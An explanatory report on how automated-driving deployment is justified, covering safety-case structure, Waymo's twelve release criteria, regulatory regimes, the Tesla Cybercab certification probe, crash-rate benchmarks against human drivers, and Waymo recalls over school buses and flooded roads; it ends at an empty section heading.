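Deciding whether to deploy a vehicle takes more than evidence such as simulated crash rates, verified networks and lists of repaired failures. A safety case sets out what the evidence is meant to show and why it shows this. Someone must then judge whether that is enough to put the vehicle on the road. This judgement needs an acceptance criterion, a condition fixed before the results are known. For automated driving, the developer usually sets it.

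### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three elements of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is something that establishes facts, such as a test result. An argument is the reasoning from the evidence to the claim. Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, with the claim about the whole system at the top. They split each claim into smaller ones until a document can support each one directly.

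The table gives a short safety case for the three-sensor car described earlier, which brakes if at least two sensors detect a pedestrian. Suppose the car drives on city streets at up to 50 km/h, and its developer accepts at most 2 failures to brake in time per 100,000 encounters with pedestrians.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The car fails to brake in time in at most 2 of 100,000 encounters | It fails only if two sensors miss the pedestrian or the brakes act too late | The three claims below |
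| The sensors miss about 1, 2 and 3 pedestrians in 1,000 | The test encounters represent the ODD | 1,000 recorded encounters |
| The sensors' misses are independent | Camera, lidar and radar work on different physical principles | Design documents |
| The car stops in time once two sensors detect a pedestrian | The tests cover the speeds and road surfaces in the ODD | Track tests |

If the misses are independent, the calculated failure rate is 1.1 per 100,000, so the car passes.

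A reviewer then points out that all three sensors need a fairly clear line of sight. If a parked van hides a pedestrian until the last moment, all three miss the pedestrian, even though they work on different physical principles. Safety engineers call such a challenge a defeater. The top claim no longer follows, although every document in the table may be accurate. If a pedestrian is hidden like this in one encounter in 5,000, the failure rate is at least 20 per 100,000, ten times the limit. As with the heavy rain earlier, the 1,000 recorded encounters would probably contain no such case.

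Driving more slowly can solve this problem, but better detection cannot. With a reaction time of 0.5 s and braking at 6 m/s², the car needs 23 m to stop from 50 km/h and about 5 m from 20 km/h. The developer could make the planner slow down beside parked vehicles and add a claim about this behaviour, with its own evidence. Removing streets with parked vans from the ODD would also answer the challenge, but it would leave few city streets to drive on.

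In *Toward a Harmonized Approach*, Loba, Salem and colleagues (2025) recommend separating the argument that risk is low from the argument that the evidence deserves trust. In the example, the track tests belong to the first argument, and a check that people labelled the 1,000 encounters correctly belongs to the second. They also want developers to show how they looked for weaknesses, for example through independent reviews or a deliberate search for defeaters (reasons the argument might fail). Outsiders can seldom look for weaknesses themselves using published material. Loba and colleagues find that companies' safety reports often leave their argument implicit. Aurora, which develops self-driving lorries, has published the structure of its argument but not the evidence.

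### What the road standards ask for

Four standards cover different parts of such a case.

- ISO 26262, the standard on malfunctions, asks engineers to rate each hazard by its severity, how often the vehicle is exposed to it and how well people can control it, and to apply stricter methods to the worse ones.
- ISO 21448, its companion on hazards without a malfunction, requires developers to look for the conditions that trigger them, such as glare, and to set acceptance criteria and targets for testing.
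- ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, deals with AI components. It would cover a detector that misses wheelchair users because its training data contained too few of them, and it requires an argument that the component is safe.
- UL 4600 deals with the safety case as a whole. Loba and colleagues note that it provides criteria for judging whether a case is acceptable, but no process for constructing one.

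For the most serious hazards, ISO 26262 sets a target for random hardware faults of less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. But it doesn't limit how often working software may overlook a person. The developer has to choose the acceptable crash rate, the required detection rate and the amount of testing, so the developer would also set the example's limit of 2 in 100,000. Favarò and colleagues write that industry and regulators still have to agree on which quantities to measure, and then on minimum benchmarks.

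Practitioners interviewed by Song and colleagues described the same problem at their companies. One used Goal Structuring Notation to organise the evidence but still found it hard to define "safe enough" in the top-level goal, a question that may involve ethical, legal and organisational judgement. Two relied partly on engineering experience when it was unclear how much testing was enough. Two others said that time and resources limited how much they tested. Nobody reported a generally effective way to set acceptance criteria, and more test data would not provide one.

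### Waymo's twelve criteria

The paper by Favarò and colleagues is the most detailed public account of how a company decides whether to deploy. Waymo applies its criteria before it releases safety-relevant software updates, moves to new areas or introduces new vehicles.

| Criterion | What Waymo examines | Form of the test |
|---|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards and their causes | Risk targets, share of analyses complete |
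| Cybersecurity | Possible attacks and their effects | Risk ranking |
| Verification and validation | Whether each requirement passes its tests | Pass or fail, with a risk rating for the gaps |
| Collision avoidance | Responses to conflicts that others start | Score against a model driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles, by severity | Rate against a human benchmark |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slowing and stranded vehicles | Rates against targets |
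| Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law | Scores and rates, plus review of sample events |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour close to pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists | Judgement informed by the other measures |
| High severity | Situations with a high potential for injury | Coverage and performance, plus judgement |
| Conservative severity estimates | Bugs, rated by the worst plausible outcome | Share of bugs resolved |
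| Risk management | Gaps between intended and expected behaviour | Risk levels and deadlines |
| Field safety | New problems after launch | Monitoring, with power to suspend service |

The most quantitative criteria are those for collision avoidance, predicted collisions, impeded progress and traffic rules. Several others measure work done, which is weaker evidence because a company can resolve 100% of its known bugs and still have missed a dangerous one. The high-severity criterion partly addresses this by tracking how often engineers discover new types of dangerous situation, which is similar to the estimates of unseen scenarios described earlier.

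No criterion formally outranks the others. Favarò and colleagues say that one failing indicator seldom determines the decision, although single events have blocked or restricted deployments in the past. The decision passes through three levels. The owner of each method writes a report and proposes targets. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. A Safety Board, which approved the targets before the evaluation began, then approves or rejects the release.

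The board also decides how to deploy. It can exclude difficult conditions such as dense fog, release the software to a few vehicles first, or cap the mileage in each city. If engineers predict one serious crash per 10 million miles (an invented figure), a cap of 2 million miles reduces the expected number of serious crashes to 0.2. The cap limits the total harm if the prediction is too optimistic, but it does not make each mile safer for other road users.

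### The model of an attentive driver

For the collision-avoidance criterion, Waymo compares its system with a simulated human driver. One model it uses, NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), represents a sober driver who is already looking at the danger, so it is a harder standard than the average driver.

Each test is a conflict that another road user starts, such as a cut-in. Engineers compare the ADS with the model driver on whether each would crash and how badly people would be hurt. The result is positive if the ADS does better, neutral if it does equally well and negative if it does worse. Each group of scenarios has its own minimum score, so a good score with cars cannot make up for a failing score with pedestrians. Within a group, good and bad results can offset each other.

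The result depends heavily on the assumptions built into the model driver. In the usual cut-in, the gap closes at 5 m/s. A model driver that responds after 1 s and brakes at 6 m/s² needs a gap of 7.1 m to avoid contact. An ADS that brakes equally hard but takes 1.3 s to recognise an unusual trailer needs 8.6 m. The result is neutral at a gap of 10 m, where neither crashes, but negative at 8 m, where only the ADS does.

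If the developers had given the model driver a response time of 1.5 s, both drivers would have crashed in the 8 m case, the model driver at a closing speed of 4.4 m/s and the ADS at 2.6 m/s. The result would have been positive, although the ADS had not changed. A reader who sees only the final score cannot tell whether it improved because of a better ADS or a slower model driver, so the response times need their own evidence from human drivers. The comparison also omits conflicts that the ADS itself creates, so the predicted collision rate or the checks on traffic rules must capture them.

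### The case for and against outside review

Waymo chooses the targets, runs the tests and approves the release. It separates some of these roles, but only among its own employees. Safety experts who do not own the test methods write the safety case, and another internal reviewer checks it for bias.

The main argument for outside review is that a company loses money when a release is late, and it makes many choices that can improve how a result looks, such as the model driver's response time and the grouping of scenarios. Outside reviewers could also compare companies. One practitioner interviewed by Song and colleagues observed that developers rarely publish comparable results or test procedures. Lee and colleagues propose, for AI systems in general, that government bodies or accredited third parties verify the evidence in a safety case. A registry would store the approved versions so that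 oversight bodies could trace changes.

One objection is that outsiders lack knowledge that the company's engineers take for granted. Loba and colleagues accept that this knowledge is often unwritten, but they propose writing it down. Another objection is that a threshold set by law could force every company to keep using a poor measure, whereas Waymo expects to revise its criteria as its methods and data improve. Nolte and colleagues add that regulators need enough expertise to judge a technology before approving it, and that waiting for new rules can put manufacturers at a disadvantage against competitors in countries that don't require advance approval.

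These objections are stronger against detailed legal thresholds than against review itself. A reviewer can check that a company set its targets before seeing the results, and that its claims follow from its evidence, without prescribing the targets or the evidence. In the pedestrian example, the reviewer found the problem with the parked van without access to the neural networks.

### Arguments for end-to-end models

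The pedestrian case works because engineers can make separate claims about each sensor. They cannot do this for a single end-to-end network, so its developer loses the reduction in test data that the three-sensor argument provided, unless an independent safety filter recovers part of it. Two practitioners told Song and colleagues that established safety arguments are harder to apply to complex AI systems. Developers have to justify their choice of scenarios, the range of conditions tested and the realism of the simulator, as well as the behaviour of a model they cannot easily interpret.

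Vision-language-action models add a new hazard because passengers can give them instructions. A passenger might tell the car to reverse while a pedestrian is behind it. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) offers two reusable argument templates, one for showing that the vehicle rejects dangerous instructions and the other for showing that it accepts suitable ones. The second is needed because a vehicle that refused every instruction would satisfy the first.

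To fill in the templates, engineers list what the system is supposed to do and the situations in which it might receive an instruction. Yu and colleagues use nine situations, including junctions, lane changes, overtaking and reversing. For each situation, the engineers work out what happens if the system fails, rate the hazard's severity, likelihood and controllability, and derive a safety goal. They also describe the outcome of following a safe instruction, which the usual hazard analysis leaves out. They then split the goals into smaller claims until the system's documentation can support each one.

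The researchers applied the method to SimLingo, a camera-based driving model that runs in the CARLA simulator. Their top-level claim is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use in the simulator, so the safety case does not cover a real car. A template also does not determine how reliable the system must be. Suppose passengers give a dangerous instruction on one trip in 1,000 and the model rejects 99% of these instructions. It would still follow one on average every 100,000 trips, and the developer would have to decide whether that is acceptable.

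### What regulators require before deployment

Regulators differ mainly in whether anyone outside the company must agree before a vehicle goes into service.

| Place | Requirement before deployment | Status |
|---|---|---|
| UN rules | Evidence of no unreasonable risk and an audited safety management system | Adopted in June 2026; UN official expects them to take effect in January 2027 |
| European Union | Type approval by an authority | Existing rules cover Levels 3 and 4 |
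| United Kingdom | Government authorisation under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | In 2025 the government planned full implementation for the second half of 2027 |
| China | Mandatory national standards for Levels 3 and 4 | In preparation in June 2026 |
| United States | Certification by the manufacturer itself | In force, with changes to the equipment standards under way |

According to WAM's *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the UN rules require a manufacturer to show that its test tools, including simulators, are credible, and to monitor and report performance after launch. The vehicle must also store safety-relevant data. These requirements address several weaknesses described in earlier sections, but auditing a simulator cannot establish a crash probability of one in a million.

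According to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, countries adopted identical rules under two agreements. Under the 1958 agreement, a vehicle approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition. The January 2027 date comes from the secretary of the UN working party that drafted the rules. WAM reported a wait of only about a month.

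In the EU, UN Regulation 157 covers Level 3 systems and Regulation 2022/1426 covers Level 4. Nolte and colleagues found that both require manufacturers to document that their system is free from unreasonable risk, but neither defines "risk" or "safety". Regulation 157 also refers to collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable, so it allows for some crashes. British law uses careful and competent human drivers as its standard, much as the UN and EU rules do.

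China helped to draft the UN rules and is basing its own standards on them. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the Chinese standards will contain more detailed technical requirements and rules on user training intended to prevent misuse.

In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and manufacturers certify that their vehicles comply. NHTSA does not normally approve a vehicle in advance, but it can investigate afterwards. States can add their own conditions. California, for example, requires permits. The federal standards mostly concern equipment and crash protection, so a vehicle can meet all of them without any test of how well its automated driving system drives.

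### The Cybercab examination

Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026 with the Cybercab, a two-seat taxi that has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. NHTSA opened an investigation the same day. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the investigation covers about 1,000 vehicles and examines how far Tesla's self-certification relied on treating some standards as inapplicable.

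The Cybercab's brakes are one example of the dispute. Rivers (2026), in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, quotes the federal rule that service brakes "shall be activated by means of a foot control". Tesla could argue that this rule does not apply to a car without a driver. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, says in International Business Times' *NHTSA Opens Safety Audit Of Tesla's Cybercab Robotaxi* that no reasonable interpretation could make the Cybercab compliant. Philip Koopman, whose work on safety definitions appeared earlier, expected Tesla to try a "creative interpretation" and warned that regulators might need years to resolve it while the cars stayed on the road.

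Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox instead obtained a temporary exemption from the federal standards before starting commercial service in July 2026, according to Protos' *Tesla drops 6% as Cybercab faces federal audit*. Such exemptions allow up to 2,500 non-compliant vehicles a year, a limit that Tesla avoids if its certification stands.

On 10 September NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests, which the company had to answer under oath. Among other things, the agency asked whether Tesla had certified the car with temporary controls and then removed them. Doing so could break a rule against disabling required safety equipment. Tesla met an extended deadline of 30 October, but Rivers reports that the company marked its entire response confidential. UA.News' *Tesla asked to classify its response to NHTSA on Cybercab safety* says only a 30-page guide for emergency services is public.

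By early November NHTSA had not found that the Cybercab breaks any standard. Its chief counsel decides on requests for confidentiality and can require a public version of the response. Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) reports that the agency also began work on eight rule changes within a year, including to the standards for brake pedals and mirrors, and that the existing standards apply until it finishes. The new rules could settle whether a driverless car needs a brake pedal, but meeting them would not show whether its software stops for pedestrians.

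## What crash records show

Once a fleet carries passengers without a driver, its crash record can be used to check the evidence that justified deployment. The record comes from real traffic, so simulator errors cannot distort it. Researchers need to compare it with a benchmark for human drivers, which is hard to estimate. Two careful estimates for San Francisco differ almost sixfold. Crash rates also leave out dangerous behaviour that has not yet caused a crash.

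### How to build a human benchmark

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes in which the automation was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, note that until June 2025 companies had to report even trivial contact, such as a car scraping its underside as it turned into a car park. Human crash counts come from police reports, which have a much higher threshold. Drivers in most places need to report only crashes that injure someone or cause about $1,000 of damage, and they often fail to report those.

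Differences in which crashes get reported can reverse a comparison between driverless cars and human drivers. In Teoh and colleagues' data, Waymo's driverless cars had 372 reported crashes on public roads over about 50 million miles, or 7.4 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.1 police-reported crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate was 83% higher than the human rate before adjustment, but 68% lower after the researchers removed crashes that an ordinary person would not have reported to the police.

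Waymo instead focuses on outcomes that are easy to recognise in both sets of records, such as injuries and airbag deployments. Its benchmark uses police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates. It excludes motorways because Waymo's cars have driven few miles on them.

Crash rates also need to be compared in the same units. In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A company counts a crash whenever one of its vehicles is involved, so its rate should be compared with 3.3. A fleet that drove exactly like people would appear to have a 78% higher crash rate than them if it were compared with 1.9.

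Crash rates also vary within a city. In an invented example, people drive 90% of their miles in the suburbs, where they have one crash per million miles, and 10% in the centre, where they have five. Their average is 1.4 crashes per million miles. A robotaxi fleet that drives half its miles in the centre should be compared with a benchmark of 3, because that is how often people would crash on the same mix of streets. Waymo reweights its benchmarks this way, using small map cells.

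The last step corrects for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo divides the police figure by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Waymo doesn't make this correction for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments. The 32% is a national estimate without a confidence interval, and reporting habits may differ between cities.

Human mileage figures are annual averages, so the human benchmark cannot account for how much of Waymo's driving happens late at night, when crash rates are higher. The benchmark also represents the average driver, so a fleet could beat it without being as safe as the careful and competent driver described in UN and EU rules.

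### Waymo's results

By the end of March 2026, Waymo had driven 220.6 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas. The table gives crashed vehicles per million miles, regardless of fault.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 | 94% |
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 | 82% |
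| Airbag deployed in the Waymo vehicle | 0.06 | 1.11 | 95% |

Crashes that injured pedestrians were 93% less frequent than in the benchmark, and those that injured cyclists or motorcyclists were each 84% less frequent. These figures show no sign of the pattern in the first section's invented fleet, which harmed more pedestrians while its average improved.

The injury result is based on about 157 crashes, compared with the 860 or so the benchmark predicts. With counts this large, chance matters little, and the 95% interval for the reduction is about 79% to 85%. The correction for unreported crashes matters more, because without it the reduction would be 73%.

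Chance matters much more for serious injuries. Waymo reports 47 fewer crashes than expected, or 3 against about 50. The Poisson interval for a count of 3 runs from 0.6 to 8.8, which gives a reduction of between 83% and 99% if the benchmark of 50 is exact. The conclusion would hold even if the benchmark were quite wrong, because human drivers would have to be almost six times safer than Waymo estimates for their figure to fall inside the interval. Waymo also needs a police report to classify an injury as serious, and it lists a crash as "unknown" until it gets one. If three of the unknown crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would fall to 88%.

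Results for single cities can mislead. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes for Austin, where it had no such crashes. But its benchmark predicts only about 2.7 there, so a fleet no better than human drivers would have had a 7% chance of having none.

On 24 September 2026, Waymo extended the record to the end of June. Over more than 270 million miles, it reports 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 82% fewer crashes with any injury. At the March benchmark rate, human drivers would have had about 61 serious-injury crashes over that distance, so a 95% reduction leaves about 3 for Waymo. The fleet therefore probably had no new serious-injury crashes in the three added months. Waymo also claims that "at least 841 people" avoided injury. That number is the estimated difference in crashes, assuming each would have injured at least one person.

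### Too few deaths to compare

Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately, because it considers its mileage too low for a significant result. Teoh and colleagues' data on human drivers show how few such crashes to expect. In the areas they studied, vehicles were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles on roads other than motorways, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. (The national figure of 1.09 used earlier counts deaths rather than vehicles, and covers all roads.) At that rate, human drivers would have been in about five fatal crashes over Waymo's 220.6 million miles.

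Waymo's category of serious injuries includes deaths, so at most three of the crashes it had classified by March were fatal. If none was, the upper limit of the 95% interval would be 3.7, below the five fatal crashes expected of human drivers. With one fatal crash, the limit would rise to 5.6 and the comparison would be inconclusive. A single crash in which a speeding driver hits a stationary robotaxi could therefore change the result. By June the expected number had risen to about six, so the reduction would still have been significant, but only just, with one fatal crash, and not significant with two.

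The company has tried to fill the gap with simulation. It reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own system. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The usual doubts about simulators apply. The test also covers only crashes that human drivers had, so it leaves out any fatal mistakes that only software makes.

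### The IIHS study

Teoh and colleagues at the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) started from 1,692 federal records for July 2021 to December 2024. Many were duplicates, and others concerned private property, manual driving or events that were not crashes. Excluding these left 736 crashes across all companies. The three researchers read the accounts and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police, ignoring damage to expensive sensors. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 of them, including 64 with driverless Waymo cars.

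| City | Waymo crashes | Miles (millions) | Waymo rate per million | Human rate | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% | −84% to −66% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% | −58% to −4% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% | −89% to −37% |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +4% | −87% to +274% |
| All | 64 | 50.0 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% | −75% to −60% |

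The city intervals are Poisson intervals that treat the human rate as exact. Austin's two crashes are compatible with a rate anywhere from one eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it, so the 4% increase provides almost no information.

The overall result depends on how the crashes were rated, and other people might rate them differently. Of the 64 crashes, 39 were rated "maybe". Teoh and colleagues counted them all, which makes Waymo's estimated reduction smaller. If they had counted only the 25 clear cases, the reduction would have been 88%. As a check, they looked for mentions of police involvement in the federal records and found them in 16% of the "no" cases, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 68% of the "yes" cases. The ratings therefore reflect real differences, although they don't match police involvement exactly.

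Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front in 2 crashes, a rate 91% below the human one. Another vehicle hit them from behind in 13 others, which was 40% below the human rate, though chance could explain that difference. The study found no improvement for cyclists. Its three cyclist crashes put Waymo 19% above the human rate, with an interval from 62% below to 269% above. Waymo's later figure of 84% fewer cyclist injury crashes is based on more data, with 9 crashes where its benchmark predicts 56.

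The study's analysis is independent, but Waymo supplied the mileage and the operators supplied the crash accounts. Two of the researchers had also worked with Waymo staff to write a checklist for such comparisons.

### Why the two benchmarks disagree

Waymo's 82% reduction is for crashes with injuries, while the 68% reduction found by Teoh and colleagues at IIHS is for all crashes serious enough to report. For injury crashes alone, Teoh and colleagues found an 81% reduction. The two studies also differ in that Waymo adds estimated unreported crashes to the human crash figures, whereas Teoh and colleagues remove minor crashes from the Waymo figures.

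That agreement partly hides a disagreement about San Francisco. The next table compares the two human benchmarks for injury crashes, in crashed vehicles per million miles. The middle column shows the rates without Waymo's correction for unreported crashes.

| City | Waymo's benchmark | Without the correction | IIHS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 2.03 | 1.38 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 2.42 | 1.65 | 1.73 |
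| Austin | 3.35 | 2.28 | 1.42 |
| San Francisco | 7.25 | 4.93 | 1.27 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the correction explains nearly the whole difference. In San Francisco, the benchmarks still differ by a factor of almost four without the correction, probably because they reflect different areas. IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland and other places across the bay. Waymo weights its benchmark towards the streets its cars use, which were mostly in the dense city itself during the study.

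Waymo's benchmark is probably fairer for San Francisco, since an average that includes quieter suburbs understates how often people crash downtown. But outsiders have to trust a more complicated calculation. Waymo's rate of 0.70 injury crashes per million miles in the city is 90% below its own benchmark and 45% below the IIHS figure. The IIHS comparison puts Waymo at a disadvantage because Waymo's count includes injuries that nobody reported to the police.

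Empty cars affect both studies. A human-driven car always has at least one occupant who could be injured, but 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS sample had none. Of the crashes involving empty cars, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% for occupied cars. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with airbag deployment fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes. This is a good argument that empty cars do not explain most of the reduction. The reduction for occupied cars alone can't be calculated, because Waymo does not publish their mileage separately.

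### Insurance claims

Insurance records do not depend on what people report to the police. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared liability claims, which other people make for damage or injury they blame on the vehicle. According to Jang, Waymo had nine property damage claims and two bodily injury claims over 25.3 million driverless miles, which were rates 88% and 92% below those of human-driven vehicles in the same areas.

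The percentages imply that human drivers would have had about 75 property claims and 25 injury claims. Because there were only two actual injury claims, the 95% interval for the injury reduction is wide, at roughly 71% to 99%. Waymo reports that the reductions were still 86% for property claims and 90% for injury claims when compared with only cars from model years 2018 to 2021. This answers much of the objection that a new robotaxi has better brakes and safety equipment than the average car.

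Insurance claims depend partly on fault. If a driver runs into the back of a stopped robotaxi, the robotaxi's insurer will seldom have to pay, but Waymo's injury statistics still include the crash. The claims are therefore better evidence about crashes that Waymo's cars cause, while the crash rates measure how often people get hurt around them. Waymo took part in the study, a weakness it shares with the company's other figures.

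### Comparing crash types without mileage

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crash types in the federal ADS reports with the mix in a national sample of police-reported crashes of human-driven vehicles. The comparison considers only crashes that have happened, so it needs no mileage data and can include every operator.

If a type of crash makes up a smaller share of an ADS's crashes than of human drivers' crashes, the ADS doesn't necessarily have fewer crashes of that type. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, and 20 of them happen during turns across oncoming traffic. An ADS that has 50 crashes over the same distance, including 5 during such turns, has half the share (10% rather than 20%) and a quarter of the number. If the ADS instead has 400 crashes, including 40 during such turns, the share is still 10%, but the number is twice that of human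 drivers.

For 2021 to 2024, Jang found two differences between ADS and human-driven crashes that held under every definition of a reportable crash tried. Turns across another vehicle's path made up 0.23 to 0.46 times as large a share of ADS crashes as of human-driven ones, and single-vehicle crashes 0.19 to 0.56 times as large a share. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the ADS vehicle hit the one in front about once for every eight times that another vehicle hit it from behind. This ratio is not purely a sign of good driving, because an ADS that brakes abruptly could produce it by getting hit more often. Waymo's own rates fit the pattern, with injury crashes between vehicles at junctions 96% below the benchmark and front-to-rear crashes only 48% below.

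A language model assigned the crash types from the operators' written accounts, and it agreed with the available federal data fields in 74% of cases. Its errors do not undermine the finding on single-vehicle crashes, because it found all 59 known cases and mistakenly added others, so the true share is even smaller. The result for turns is less certain because no federal field identifies these crashes directly. A rough check using only the recorded movements also did not confirm the difference when Jang reweighted the human sample to resemble ADS driving conditions.

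The model's output also tended to reflect the operators' point of view. The contact points showed that the ADS vehicle hit the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified only 7 of these. Jang therefore used the contact points for the rear-end result.

Towing records can also mislead, because companies often recover a car that can no longer drive itself, even if the damage is slight. In 791 crashes only the ADS vehicle needed a tow, and in 159 the other vehicle did. A researcher who treats every tow as a sign of a serious crash would conclude that reversing crashes are ten times over-represented among ADS crashes. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no reversing crashes remained in the sample.

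### Tesla and other operators

Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily and other companies do not, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (July 2026). Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles, so nobody outside the other companies can calculate their crash rates.

Crash reports alone do not show whether driverless cars crash more often than human drivers, because the rate also depends on how many miles the cars drove. Teoh and colleagues found 41 police-reportable crashes, mostly in San Francisco, of driverless cars run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. If those cars drove 17 million miles, their crash rate equalled the study's human rate for that city. At 8.5 million miles it would have been twice the human rate, and at 34 million miles half.

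Neither study's comparison with human drivers covers Tesla's Cybercab service, which started later. The service's crash reports can show what kinds of crashes its cars have, but not whether they crash more or less often than people unless the mileage for the same period is also known. Mileage driven with a safety supervisor on board would not be a substitute, because the supervisor may prevent crashes that a driverless car would have.

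Companies record driverless cars differently in crash reports. Waymo enters "none" as the type of operator, while Cruise entered a remote operator. Jang found that selecting "none" for 2021 to 2024 returns 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company. A researcher who used this filter to find driverless crashes could mistake data almost entirely from Waymo for data on the whole industry.

The federal system also depends on operators to report fully. In 2023 a Cruise vehicle dragged a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, and NHTSA later took action against the company for an incomplete report. Companies can also redact their written accounts, in some cases completely. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to limit these redactions, adopt the injury scale that police use, and require companies to report monthly mileage by location, with separate figures for driverless and supervised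 driving.

### Stopped school buses

Waymo's figures combine all its software versions since driverless service began, so one bad release would barely change them. If a release doubled the injury crash rate for seven weeks while the fleet drove two million miles a week, it would cause about ten extra crashes, and the overall reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to 81%. A release that broke traffic law without causing a crash would not affect the figure.

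Such a release went out in August 2025. All US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. According to NHTSA, a federal investigation followed an incident in which a driverless Waymo car stopped for a school bus and then drove around the front of it. The car passed close to students who were getting off and continued past the extended stop arm on the other side.

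NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), written by Waymo, gives the cause. The software already had a feature to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The August release changed how the system predicts other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way, and the car drove off. Waymo knew of 12 citations for this between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions. It installed a correction in all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November. It filed the recall in December, after its Safety Board had also considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally.

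Incidents continued after the correction. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from an NHTSA official to Waymo, mentions 19 incidents documented by the Austin school district, which had asked the company to stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times. CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* reports a twentieth, after the date on which Waymo said it had fixed the fault. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating further incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026.

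NHTSA opened a formal query into the recall on 6 November 2026, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, and NHTSA is examining whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the correction. Waymo says it has greatly improved the behaviour and has had no citations since March. That period includes the summer holidays, and a violation can lead to a citation only if somebody notices it.

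A search for collisions could easily have missed this fault, because the cars could pass a bus without hitting anyone. A search for violations of the traffic rule had a better chance. In the notation of temporal logic, the requirement is

$$G\big(\text{stopped for bus}\ \Rightarrow\ (v=0)\ U\ \text{arm retracted}\big)$$

where $v$ is the car's speed. Once the car has stopped for the bus, it must stay still until the arm is back in. Engineers could have run this as a regression test on each release, with different waiting times and with other traffic behind the car. The run has to include the whole wait, since a test that ends when the car stops would pass the faulty software. Testing the prediction module alone might not have revealed the problem either, because the danger came from how the planner used the new predictions.

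Showing with 95% confidence that the repaired system commits violations in fewer than one in 1,000 encounters takes about 3,000 encounters without a violation, by the same Poisson rule as for crashes. The encounters also have to vary, because some of the later incidents may have had another cause, such as a stop arm that the cameras missed, which repeating the original case would not reveal.

### Flooded roads and closed lanes

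On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), written by Waymo, the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The same day, Waymo restricted where and when its cars may drive if flooding is likely on faster roads. The recall covers 3,791 vehicles and software going back to March 2022. The final remedy was still in development when NHTSA acknowledged the recall.

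The car would have passed a test of perception alone because it detected the water, but the system responded wrongly. Engineers could have tested the response easily, without simulating the water itself, by giving the planner a simulated report of deep water and checking whether the car stopped. They would first have had to specify that it must stop, and a missing requirement like this is the kind of gap that developers following ISO 21448 look for. Ordinary driving was a poor way to find the gap because floods are so rare, and Waymo had driven more than 200 million miles before this incident led to a recall.

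A further recall in 2026 concerned closed construction zones on motorways. According to NHTSA, the software could let a car enter a closed zone and continue at speed. Waymo again narrowed the ODD, this time by restricting motorway driving, while it worked on a software correction. Waymo's published comparison with human drivers excludes motorways, so a crash in such a zone would not have changed its percentages. Scenario tests with unusual layouts of cones and barriers could have exposed the fault, as could checking the planned path against a complete, current list of closed roads.

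### The child in Santa Monica

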